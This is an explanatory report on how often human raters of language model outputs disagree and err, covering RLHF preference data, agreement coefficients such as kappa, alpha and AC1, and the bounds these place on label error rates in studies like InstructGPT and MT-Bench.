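# How often human raters of language model outputs disagree, and how often they are wrong

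## What raters of model outputs do, and what counts as an error

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. The companies that build these models pay people to read the replies and judge which of two is better, whether one is harmful, or whether its claims are true. Researchers call these people labelers, annotators, evaluators or raters. Many are crowdworkers, who find the work through an online labor platform and usually have no special knowledge of the subject. Others are expert raters, whom the companies choose for their professional knowledge. The judgments help train new models and provide the answer keys for tests that compare models.

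A prompt in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows what raters' work is like. The paper introduced InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on the judgments of about 40 contractors, and uses the prompt to illustrate the model's simple mistakes. The prompt asks what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3, the older model, answered that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because pumpkins are strong magnets, and that the ball would then bounce off. InstructGPT answered that nobody can accurately predict the result, listed the ball's size, weight and density among the unknowns, and offered outcomes from a knocked-over pumpkin to an obliterated one. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode.

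A rater comparing these two replies can reasonably pick the evasive one over the false one, even though the evasive reply is still poor. Lambert makes the general point in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown. A label can therefore be sound even when both replies are wrong.

### The forms a judgment takes

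The pumpkin replies could pass through any of these:

- A preference comparison, in which the rater says which reply is better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, gave raters six steps, from the first reply being much better to the second being much better, with no tie but with an option for "neither response is valid". Raters also had to justify the choice in a sentence or two. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine replies at once. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and each reply takes part in eight of them, so one badly misplaced reply can spoil up to eight comparisons.
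- A score on a scale. InstructGPT's raters gave each reply 1 to 7 for overall quality.
- A harm label, usually a yes or no. The same raters marked whether a reply contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did it differently at Anthropic: crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then picked the *more* harmful of two replies.
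- A verdict on correctness. Pumpkins are not magnets.
- A written correction. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, a companion dataset, collected two to ten sentences of criticism per rater and sent them to a separate pool of people, who edited the reply accordingly. Early in the project many editors ignored the criticism and changed whatever they themselves thought needed changing.
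- An entry in an answer key, i.e. the stored answers or test programs against which a benchmark (a standard test for models) marks replies right or wrong. Somebody decides once that "it explodes" is the answer, and every model that takes the test then faces that decision.

Ordinary users add judgments of their own when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in a chat product.

### Where a label goes

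Comparisons matter because developers use them to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect comparisons into a preference dataset and use it to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply raters would choose. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score, *r*. The predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean 50%, and a reply that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until the replies that raters chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. The language model then writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If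 raters often picked answers like the magnet story, the reward model would come to give confident nonsense high scores, and the language model would produce more of it, even on prompts that no rater ever saw.

The evasive pumpkin reply may be a mild case of this. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges too much partly because they told raters to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one does not know. That instruction could have caused the hedging even if no rater made a mistake.

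Designers of these systems allowed for rater mistakes early on. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained a reward model on comparisons between short clips of behavior, and assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however obvious the better clip. If random answers split evenly, the predicted chance that the rater picks the better clip cannot exceed 95%. The 10% was an assumption, so it doesn't show how often raters actually made mistakes.

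### Disagreement and error

Two raters disagree when they give different labels to the same item, so counting disagreements requires only their labels. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same label.

In this report, an error is a rater's label that differs from a reference label supported by a proof, a test, a source text or an expert decision. Calling a label an error does not blame the rater, who may have had no way of knowing better, or only two minutes to find out. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists "errors" among the causes of disagreement, but there the word means faults in the replies, such as invented facts, that raters then disagree about.

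Raters can agree and both be wrong, or disagree without either being wrong. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Two raters who preferred such a reply would agree, though clicking the link would have shown them the problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, with one reply of 356 words and another of 53. A rater who wants a list of considerations and a rater who wants a short answer will choose differently, and neither seems to have made an error.

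If an item has exactly one correct label and two raters disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. Raters who agree can still both be wrong, and how much we can infer about error from their agreement is a statistical question. Whether an item has only one correct label depends on what the rater has to judge.

### What can settle the matter

Sometimes a proof or a test can. One prompt in Zhang and colleagues' collection is a sum in scrambled type, which reads as three times nine minus seven. The answer is 20, and a rater who marks 21 as correct has made an error that needs no second opinion. Programs allow something similar: a function that computes binomial coefficients must return 10 for the inputs 5 and 2, and anyone can run it and look. (A program can of course pass every test that somebody thought to write and fail on the next input, so a test is weaker than a proof.)

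Even here, the proof settles a preference comparison only when exactly one of the replies is correct. When both are correct, raters have to choose on clarity, length or tone. For the scrambled sum, one reply said that the expression could not be evaluated and the other proposed an interpretation. If that interpretation is right, the second reply is better on arithmetic grounds, but arithmetic can't settle whether a model should guess at garbled input at all.

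Other questions take expertise, time and sources to answer. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about daily ibuprofen for back pain, and one reply calls it safe while the other warns of bleeding. A pharmacist with the standard references can establish that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. A label on such a question is wrong when it contradicts what qualified people conclude after checking carefully. This standard is weaker than proof, since experts sometimes differ and evidence changes, and a reference label can itself be mistaken. A crowdworker in a hurry also can't do the checking it requires. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the NVIDIA team required a relevant degree for science items and work experience in software engineering for code. It encouraged raters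 to search the internet but prohibited them from asking a language model.

Some questions put to raters have no factual answer. Another of Zhang and colleagues' prompts asks for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and raters compare a reply that opens in a "mumbling pot" with one that opens in a "kitchen-bramble". A rater who clicks the wrong button, or doesn't notice that one of the poems leaves out the recipe, has made an error. Some requirements on a poem can also be checked, as in Lambert's example of a goldfish poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. But a rater who reads both bean poems carefully and prefers the second has not made an error, even if the other raters disagree.

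A label may still not mean what its users think it means. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to distinguish four possibilities behind a recorded preference. The rater may have no preference and answer only because the form requires it, as when rating a routine greeting. The rater may form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and would have answered differently if the wording or order had changed. The form may be unclear, so that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and neither answers the intended question. Or the preference may be real, in which case it should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded. Repeating the question exposes many of these problems but not a misread criterion, because a rater who always reads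 "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. The argument is strongest for value-laden judgments such as political neutrality or harm. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably do have stable preferences where one reply is clearly better than the other.

Many items fall between these cases, and whether a label counts as an error can depend on who judges it. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if the person who gave it no longer accepted any of their reasons for it. One item paired a sentence that put the price of newspaper inserts as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece with a sentence that said they can cost as much as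 $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later took it back, but two of the other three thought the label made sense. The label was an error under the study's rule, but would not have been if the other annotators had decided by majority vote.

### Errors against written instructions

Instructions can set a standard for questions that have no independent right answer, so that a label counts as an error if it misapplies them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish labeling that surveys raters' own beliefs from labeling that asks raters to apply one belief set out in guidelines. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. Average agreement was 73.9% in the group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 72.5% in the group given only a short definition of hate speech,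 and 93.7% in the group given detailed guidelines. The gain therefore came from the detail, not from merely having a definition. The study used social media posts rather than model outputs, and high agreement does not prove that raters applied the guidelines correctly.

Some preference datasets have rules that make certain labels errors. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters of multilingual items had to penalize replies in an unexpected language, so a rater who rewards an English story written in answer to a French prompt has made an error, even if the story is good. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers define helpfulness and harmfulness by their own intuitions, so far fewer of their labels could break a rule.

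When instructions define what counts as an error, changing the instructions can change which ratings are errors. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they had raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. A much more helpful but slightly less truthful reply could still win, but only outside high-stakes domains such as medical or legal advice. The same choice between the same two replies could therefore be correct in one phase and an error in the other. Röttger and colleagues add that when raters disagree under written rules, the guidelines may be at fault.

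### Why most published figures are agreement rates

Studies measure agreement between raters more often than error, mostly because of cost. Measuring agreement takes a second rater, while measuring error takes a reference label for every item, which means a proof, a set of tests or hours of an expert's time. For some items, such as poems about beans, no reference label can be obtained on any budget.

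Often only one person rates each comparison. Most InstructGPT comparisons were each labeled by one contractor, and Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, observe that the major public preference datasets provide either one annotator's label or a single label that merges several, so outsiders cannot see who dissented. Cost explains some of this. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as a smaller one. When most comparisons in a dataset have only one rater, any agreement rate must be calculated from the comparisons that more than one person judged.

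Teams that pay for several labels per item tend to use disagreement as a proxy for error. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, dropped about 10% of its samples because raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, while acknowledging that such gaps can reflect taste as well as misunderstanding. For *HelpSteer3*, the team inspected early feedback, judged that a rater who disagrees with four others tends to be wrong, and kept only the three raters who agreed most. That judgment may well be right for most items, but the method uses the majority label as the reference label, so it would miss the error when all the raters liked a reply with a dead link.

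## How agreement is calculated, and what error rate it implies

Two people who label replies by tossing coins will give the same label about half the time. An agreement rate therefore means little until we know how often the raters would have matched by chance. Statisticians have several ways to estimate this, and they can give very different numbers for the same labels.

When more than two people judge each item, researchers usually average agreement over pairs of raters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines agreement as the chance that two different raters, picked at random, give the same vote on a randomly picked question. Suppose three raters compare two replies and vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of raters matches, so agreement on this item is 1/3, even though two of the three raters chose the same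 reply.

### Correcting for luck

The best-known correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

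OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time. If the two replies appear in random order, each rater should pick the left one about half the time, so random votes would match on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of items. Kappa is then (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, which means the raters' agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Now suppose that two raters check 1,000 replies for harm, each flags 10% of them, and they agree on 90%. Only one set of counts fits:

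| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Rater 1 passes | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Two raters who each flagged a random 10% of the replies would both pass 81% of them and both flag 1%, so p_e is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, slightly lower than for the preference comparisons, although the agreement rate is 17 points higher. The lower kappa is reasonable because most of the 90% consists of harmless replies that nobody would flag, and the table shows that when one rater flags a reply, the other flags it too only half the time.

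*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If one of two labels appears 95% of the time, two raters who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of items on average, so 90% agreement is slightly below chance.

Krippendorff's alpha approaches the problem from the side of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. For two raters and unordered labels, alpha is usually close to kappa. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it lets the researcher treat some disagreements as worse than others.

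How alpha weights different disagreements can matter a lot when raters may vote for a tie. Suppose that A and B each get 40% of the votes, ties get 20%, and pairs of raters agree on 63% of items. If every disagreement counts the same, alpha is 0.42. The usual distance for ordered labels puts the tie in the middle, and with these vote shares it counts a disagreement between A and B four times as heavily as one involving a tie. With the same 63% agreement rate, alpha is then 0.77 if every disagreement involves a tie and 0.08 if every disagreement is between A and B.

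Artstein and Poesio's survey of these coefficients and their assumptions, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argues that weighted measures like alpha may suit many labeling tasks better than kappa, but that weighting makes the result even harder to interpret. The example above seems to support both points.

### When nearly everything gets the same label

Some researchers think kappa is too harsh on lopsided labels such as the harm flags, and prefer Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different p_e. With two labels, p_e is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters give one of the labels. With Q labels, p_e is the sum of π(1 − π) over all the labels, divided by Q − 1. AC1 is based on the idea that raters agree by luck only when they are guessing, and that lopsided labels suggest they seldom guess.

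For balanced comparisons, AC1's p_e is 50%, so AC1 equals kappa. For the harm labels, AC1's p_e is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88, twice the kappa of 0.44.

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) chose AC1 for this reason in *LiveMedBench*, a medical benchmark. They had a language model turn doctors' advice into criteria for grading answers, and two physicians judged whether 292 of those criteria were clinically accurate and relevant. One physician approved 95.9% of them and the other 91.1%, with an AC1 of 0.89. The paper cites a convention that calls any value above 0.8 "almost perfect" agreement.

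Working backward from the published figures gives a raw agreement rate of about 90% and a Cohen's kappa of about 0.22. One physician rejected 12 criteria and the other rejected 26, but only about five criteria can have been on both lists. The high AC1 reflects the fact that both physicians found most of the criteria acceptable. Two physicians would mostly not pick out the same bad criteria, and kappa is a better guide to that, though publishing the counts would be better still.

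### One set of votes, several agreement rates

The choice of items and of comparison can change the result as much as the choice of coefficient. For example, Zheng and colleagues reported the same votes in several ways when they introduced the benchmark MT-Bench. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six language models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. Each person judged at least 20 questions, could vote for either answer or a tie, and was told to use the tie button sparingly.

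For the first question of each conversation, two raters agreed 63% of the time with ties counted and 81% without them. For the follow-up, the figures were 67% and 82%.

Part of this gap is luck, since random votes match a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. Correcting for luck with these baselines turns the 63% into 0.45 and the 81% into 0.62, which still leaves a gap. Excluding ties also removes many of the hard cases. For the first question, Zheng and colleagues list 721 votes with ties and 479 without. If each vote represents one pair of raters, leaving out ties discards a third of the pairs, and only about 27% of those discarded pairs agreed.

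The 81% is a fair measure of how often two raters pick the same reply when both have a definite preference. In a project that allows ties, a second rater would repeat the first one's label less often than that.

Zheng and colleagues also compared individual raters with the majority label and found agreement of 81% to 83% with ties included and 90% to 91% without. These figures are much higher than the pairwise ones, but almost all of the difference is arithmetic, because the majority seems to include the rater's own vote. When only two people have judged an item and they disagree, neither side has a majority, and each rater gets half credit. Raters who agree on 63% of items then score 63% + 37%/2 = 81.5% against the majority, and raters who agree on 81% score 90.5%. "81% agreement" on MT-Bench could therefore refer either to pairs of raters without ties or to individual raters against the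 majority with ties.

The same problem affects a later analysis. Haldar and Hockenmaier took the 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human ratings, 599 of which had exactly two. They reported an accuracy of 0.827 between human judges beside an alpha of only 0.478, and concluded that accuracy inflates agreement because it ignores luck. It does ignore luck. However, they define accuracy as agreement with the majority human vote, so the 0.827 belongs next to the 81% to 83% from the original paper, not next to the 63%. If they gave half credit for split votes as the original did, 0.827 corresponds to a pairwise agreement rate of about 65%. A good part of the drop from 0.827 to 0.478 would then come from letting raters vote in the majority that they were compared with. (Their alpha also puts the tie between A and B, so it penalizes reversals more than disagreements with a tie.)

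When a rater in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed GPT-4's reasoning and let the rater change the vote. Raters considered the reasoning reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. If the agreement figures include changed votes, they overstate how often people agree when they judge alone.

### From agreement to error

None of these statistics says how often raters are wrong. To get from agreement to error we need assumptions, and it helps to begin with very strong ones. Suppose that every item has exactly one correct label out of two, and that each rater gets it wrong with the same probability *e*, independently of the other rater. Both are right with probability (1 − e)² and both are wrong with probability e². Since there are only two labels, raters who are both wrong have given the same label, so they agree as well. The agreement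 rate is therefore

a = (1 − e)² + e²

and solving for the error rate gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

The other solution, above one half, would mean that raters do worse than coin tosses. For a = 0.726, the square root of 2a − 1 is 0.672 and the error rate is 16.4%. On balanced comparisons, 2a − 1 equals kappa, so under these assumptions a kappa of 0.45 corresponds to an error rate of 16.4%.

The weakest assumption here is that all items are equally hard. A rater can quickly see that the magnet story about the pumpkin is false, but may need an hour to decide which of two competent replies about tax law is better. In MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two models widened, which is some indirect evidence that items vary in difficulty.

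So we let the error rate differ from item to item and assume only that it never exceeds one half, meaning that no item is mislabeled by most raters. If e_i is the chance that a rater mislabels item *i*, two raters disagree about that item with probability 2e_i(1 − e_i).

- **The highest possible mean error is 1 − a.** Since e_i is at most one half, 1 − e_i is at least one half, and the chance of disagreement is at least e_i. Averaging over all items, the mean error cannot exceed the disagreement rate.
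- **The lowest possible mean error is the equal-rate value.** The curve 2e(1 − e) bends downward, so for a given mean error, raters disagree most when all items are equally hard. If the items vary in difficulty, it takes more error to produce the same amount of disagreement.

For an agreement rate of 72.6%, the mean error therefore lies between 16.4% and 27.4%.

If raters are certain and right on half the items and toss a coin on the rest, they agree on all of the first half and on half of the second, or 75% of items overall. They are wrong on half of the second half, so the error rate is 25%, whereas the equal-rate formula would have given 14.6%. An error rate of 25% is also the highest that the assumptions allow for 75% agreement, since every item is either certain or a coin toss.

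| Agreement rate | Kappa on balanced labels | Lowest mean error | Highest mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 22.6% | 35% |
| 72.6% | 0.45 | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 14.6% | 25% |
| 81% | 0.62 | 10.6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 2.6% | 5% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier describe 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. On balanced labels, that means agreeing on 90% of items, and raters who meet the threshold could still be wrong on one item in ten.

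These ranges apply only when there are two labels. With three labels, two raters can both be wrong and still disagree, so the 63% agreement in MT-Bench needs a different calculation. That would require first deciding when a tie is the correct answer.

Differences between raters matter less than differences between items, at least if a project draws its pairs of raters at random from a large pool. If the items are equally hard, the equal-rate formula then still gives the pool's average error, however much individual raters vary. With one fixed pair, the formula's estimate can be too high. For example, if one rater is never wrong and the other is wrong on 27.4% of items, they agree on 72.6% of items, and their average error is 13.7%.

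### Why the spread of errors matters

It may seem that a range of 16.4% to 27.4% is precise enough for practical purposes. But the two ends call for different remedies.

A project might hire three raters per item and keep the majority label. If each rater independently has a 16.4% chance of error on every item, the majority label is wrong on only 7.2% of items, so paying for extra raters works well. If raters instead guess at random between two labels on 54.8% of items and make no errors on the rest, the majority label is wrong on 27.4% of all items, as often as a single rater's label.

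Throwing out the items on which raters disagree has the same weakness. Under equal error rates, about 3.7% of the labels that two raters agree on are wrong. In the coin-toss case 18.9% are wrong, because the raters agree on half of the coin-toss items and half of those agreed labels are wrong. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argue in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* that high overall agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for extracting a reliable subset of the labels, and they develop a method for estimating how much error remains in the agreed subset. In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues use agreement statistics to estimate how label errors are distributed, and train models with those estimates.

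A third rater per item doesn't help us tell whether errors are spread evenly or come from coin tosses. If the raters are interchangeable and the two replies appear in random order, all three will agree on 58.9% of items in both cases. Four raters per item are enough to distinguish the cases, since they should split two against two on about 11% of items if the errors are spread evenly and on about 21% if they come from coin tosses. However, few preference datasets have four independent ratings per item.

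For rare labels, the overall error rate also hides which kind of mistake raters make. Go back to the 1,000 replies that two raters checked for harm. At least two very different situations would produce exactly the counts in that table:

- About 53 of the replies are harmful, and raters mislabel 5.3% of all replies. Each rater then catches 50 harmful replies and also flags 50 harmless ones, so half of the flags are false alarms.
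- 200 of the replies are harmful. Raters never flag a harmless reply, but each of them misses half of the harmful ones.

These two cases are the ends of the range for 90% agreement, with error rates of 5.3% and 10%. The agreement rate, kappa, alpha and AC1 are the same in both, but a company in the first case should probably ask its raters to flag less, while a company in the second has four times as much harmful output as it might think.

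### Where the calculation breaks down

The range assumes that there is no item that most raters get wrong, and agreement data cannot test this. Two raters agree on an item with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% whether 90% of raters label it correctly or 90% label it incorrectly, but the error rate is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second.

Suppose a fifth of the items are misleading, such as a confident reply with a dead link, and 90% of raters judge them wrongly, while 90% judge the other items correctly. The agreement rate is then 82%, which would imply an error rate of 10% to 18%, but the true error rate is 26%. On the misleading items, more agreement means more error, and a majority vote raises the error rate further. Experiments with known answers show that such items exist.

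Independence can fail as well. *Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009) points out that annotators may differ on hard cases because they lean toward different categories rather than because their attention randomly slips. Suppose again that half the items are certain and half are hard, but that raters now decide the hard ones by length, and the longer reply is correct on half of those. Each rater is wrong on 25% of all items. If both prefer the longer reply, they agree on everything. If one prefers the longer reply and the other the shorter, they agree on only 50% of items. When raters decided the hard items by coin toss, they agreed on 75%. An error rate of 25% is therefore compatible with agreement rates of 50%, 75% and 100%. Raters who all consult the same chatbot would create the same problem as raters who all like long replies.

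Without assuming that raters err independently and that no item fools most of them, the agreement rate gives only wide bounds on the average error rate. With two possible labels and one correct answer, exactly one rater is wrong in every disagreement between two raters, so the average error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate. For 72.6% agreement, the minimum is 13.7%. The maximum is 86.3%, which would require the raters to be wrong every time they agree. That is implausible for real raters, but ruling it out requires outside knowledge about the items.

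Even the minimum error rate is valid only if every item has a correct answer. If the uncertain half of the items in the coin-toss example were matters of taste, like the replies about the gold and silver necklaces, the raters would still agree on 75% of items but would have made no errors. In a dataset with both kinds of item, mistakes and differences in taste both affect the agreement rate, and we can't tell from the labels how much each contributes. The range of 16.4% to 27.4% would therefore describe InstructGPT's raters only if one reply in every pair was really better, which seems unlikely for a dataset that includes requests for stories and poems.

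## Agreement in the preference data behind early assistants

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published agreement figures for raters who judged their models between 2020 and 2023. Those models were far weaker than the models of 2026, and raters may agree more or less often about the replies of newer models. The papers are still useful because they describe who the raters were and how the companies chose them and treated ties, which often helps explain why one figure is higher than another.

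### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI tried RLHF on summaries before it built InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, about two thirds of which dealt with relationships. Raters from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies first read two summaries and wrote down what each seemed to mean, because an ambiguous summary can look clear to someone who has already read the post. They then read the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better.

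In paid training, new raters sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the weakest performers as the project went on. The agreement rates therefore come from raters whom OpenAI had trained, and partly selected, to agree with its researchers.

When measuring agreement, the researchers ignored how confident each person was and left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, so random choices would match half the time. Across the training data, raters agreed with the researchers 73% ± 3% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. The least proficient raters matched the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model after training with human feedback. The most proficient raters reached about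 85% on the easiest pairs, where a model had written one summary and a person the other.

The researchers did not agree with each other much more often, at about 65% on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had missed something or read it differently. But colleagues can also persuade each other to adopt the same preferences, and their judgments are no longer independent once they have conferred, so 95% agreement doesn't show that 95% of the labels were right.

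One of the harder posts came from a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she worried about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary mentioned her trouble with the bridal party but also said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses much of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second, so two of them picked at random would agree only 43% of the time. The instructions gave more weight to the essence of a post than to accuracy but said there were no firm rules for trading one off against the other, so it is hard to call either group wrong.

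### When raters seem to agree better with researchers than researchers do

For summaries from one small model, raters agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that the raters were at least as good as the researchers, or that 73% is about as much agreement as the task allows.

However, raters agreed with each other on only 69% of the comparisons from this model, and the three figures are hard to reconcile. If two large groups judge the same pair of summaries independently, and a share *p* of one group and a share *q* of the other prefer summary A, then the average agreement rate within the groups is higher than the rate between them by (p − q)². Agreement between the groups can therefore never exceed the average of the rates within them, which here is 71%, but the published rate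 between groups is 77%. The rates probably come from different sets of comparisons, though the small number of researchers and sampling error may also contribute.

The rates also varied with the model that wrote the summaries. Raters agreed with each other on 71% ± 3% of pairs from a larger model without human feedback training, and on 60% ± 6% of pairs from a model of the same size after that training. The margins are wide, so this is only weak evidence that agreement falls as models improve. A drop would make sense, because training pushes a model's outputs toward the same strengths, leaving raters fewer differences to judge by.

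### What a majority of three adds

When Stiennon and colleagues replaced single labels with the most common label from three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. This comparison used only items that enough people had judged.

This can be checked against the two extreme patterns of error described earlier. If all comparisons are equally hard and raters err independently, 72% agreement between raters implies that each is wrong 16.8% of the time and a majority of three is wrong 7.5% of the time. A researcher who is also wrong 16.8% of the time would agree with a single rater on 72% of comparisons and with the majority on 78%. If raters instead choose at random on the hard comparisons, agreement with the researchers stays at 72% even when the majority is used.

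The observed 77% is much closer to the first pattern. This may be partly luck, since the 72% agreement between raters comes from all the training data and the rise to 77% comes from a subset. Still, it suggests that on most comparisons the raters tended to agree with the researchers, and that a single rater often missed what three would have found. This favors paying for extra labels, but OpenAI usually bought only one per comparison, to collect as many comparisons as possible.

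OpenAI also tried throwing out doubtful labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Raters' low-confidence labels were less useful than their confident ones, but including them still improved the reward model. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

Even if labels are right 65% of the time, a reward model learns from thousands of them, so random mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes that most raters share do not cancel out, and testing the model against more human labels would not reveal them, because those labels would contain the same mistakes.

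Labels that look like errors can also be sound. In a separate test on news articles, raters scored the first three sentences of an article higher, on average, than the summary a person had written for the news site. To see whether the raters had made a mistake, the researchers checked a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of them, the rater had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Of the 20 human-written summaries in those comparisons, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that was not in it. The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably and that the human-written summaries were the problem.

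### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues moved from summaries to the prompts OpenAI's customers submitted, which ranged from requests for stories to questions about code. To be hired, candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank replies much as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement, and write good replies to delicate prompts. The researchers also hired a second group, called held-out labelers, from the same vendors. These labelers did not take the screening test and did not produce any of the training data.

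The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time, and the unscreened, held-out raters agreed 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time. The margins of error can't easily explain the gap, but the held-out raters may have had easier pairs to compare. Their role was to evaluate finished models, and such evaluations often set a strong model against a weak one, while most of the training comparisons came from closely related models. The gap therefore doesn't show that screening made raters worse.

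The paper first calls these rates "quite high", using the 73% agreement among the summary researchers as the benchmark, and later notes that the raters disagree on many examples. Both descriptions are fair, but the 73% is a weak benchmark because it comes from the small-model comparisons whose figures are hard to reconcile.

Ties also make the 72.6% harder to interpret. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark replies of similar quality as tied on its ranking screen, then dropped the ties when it trained the reward model. The kappa of 0.45 calculated earlier assumes that the agreement rate excludes ties. If ties counted as a third label and made up a fifth of the votes, random votes would match 36% of the time, and the same 72.6% would give a kappa of 0.57.

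Few of the disagreements seem to have come from raters who found the instructions unclear. In a voluntary survey, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made their task clear, and more than half agreed strongly. The researchers did have to change some of the questions. They first asked whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but raters had to speculate too much about how somebody might use the text, so the researchers switched to more specific questions, such as whether the reply contained violent content.

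Raters also had to guess what the customer wanted, since they saw only the prompt. If a customer asked for ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career, two raters might agree on which list was better but both misjudge what that customer would find useful, a mistake that can't be detected by measuring agreement.

### How well a reward model can predict a rater

The same paper tested whether a reward model learns the habits of particular raters or preferences that raters share. The researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted 72.4% ± 0.4% of the preferences of raters whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% ± 0.9% of the preferences of the others. The drop was only about three points, so most of what the models had learned applied to new raters,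 at least those who had passed the same screening.

No model could get close to 100% accuracy in predicting an individual rater's choices, because even the best possible predictor, which would always name the reply that most raters prefer, would miss whenever that rater dissented. If raters agree with each other 72.6% of the time, the error range calculated earlier means that such a predictor would match a single rater on between 72.6% and 83.6% of comparisons. With an accuracy of 72.4%, InstructGPT's reward models could therefore have been almost as accurate as possible or about 11 points short, and the agreement rate isn't enough to determine which.

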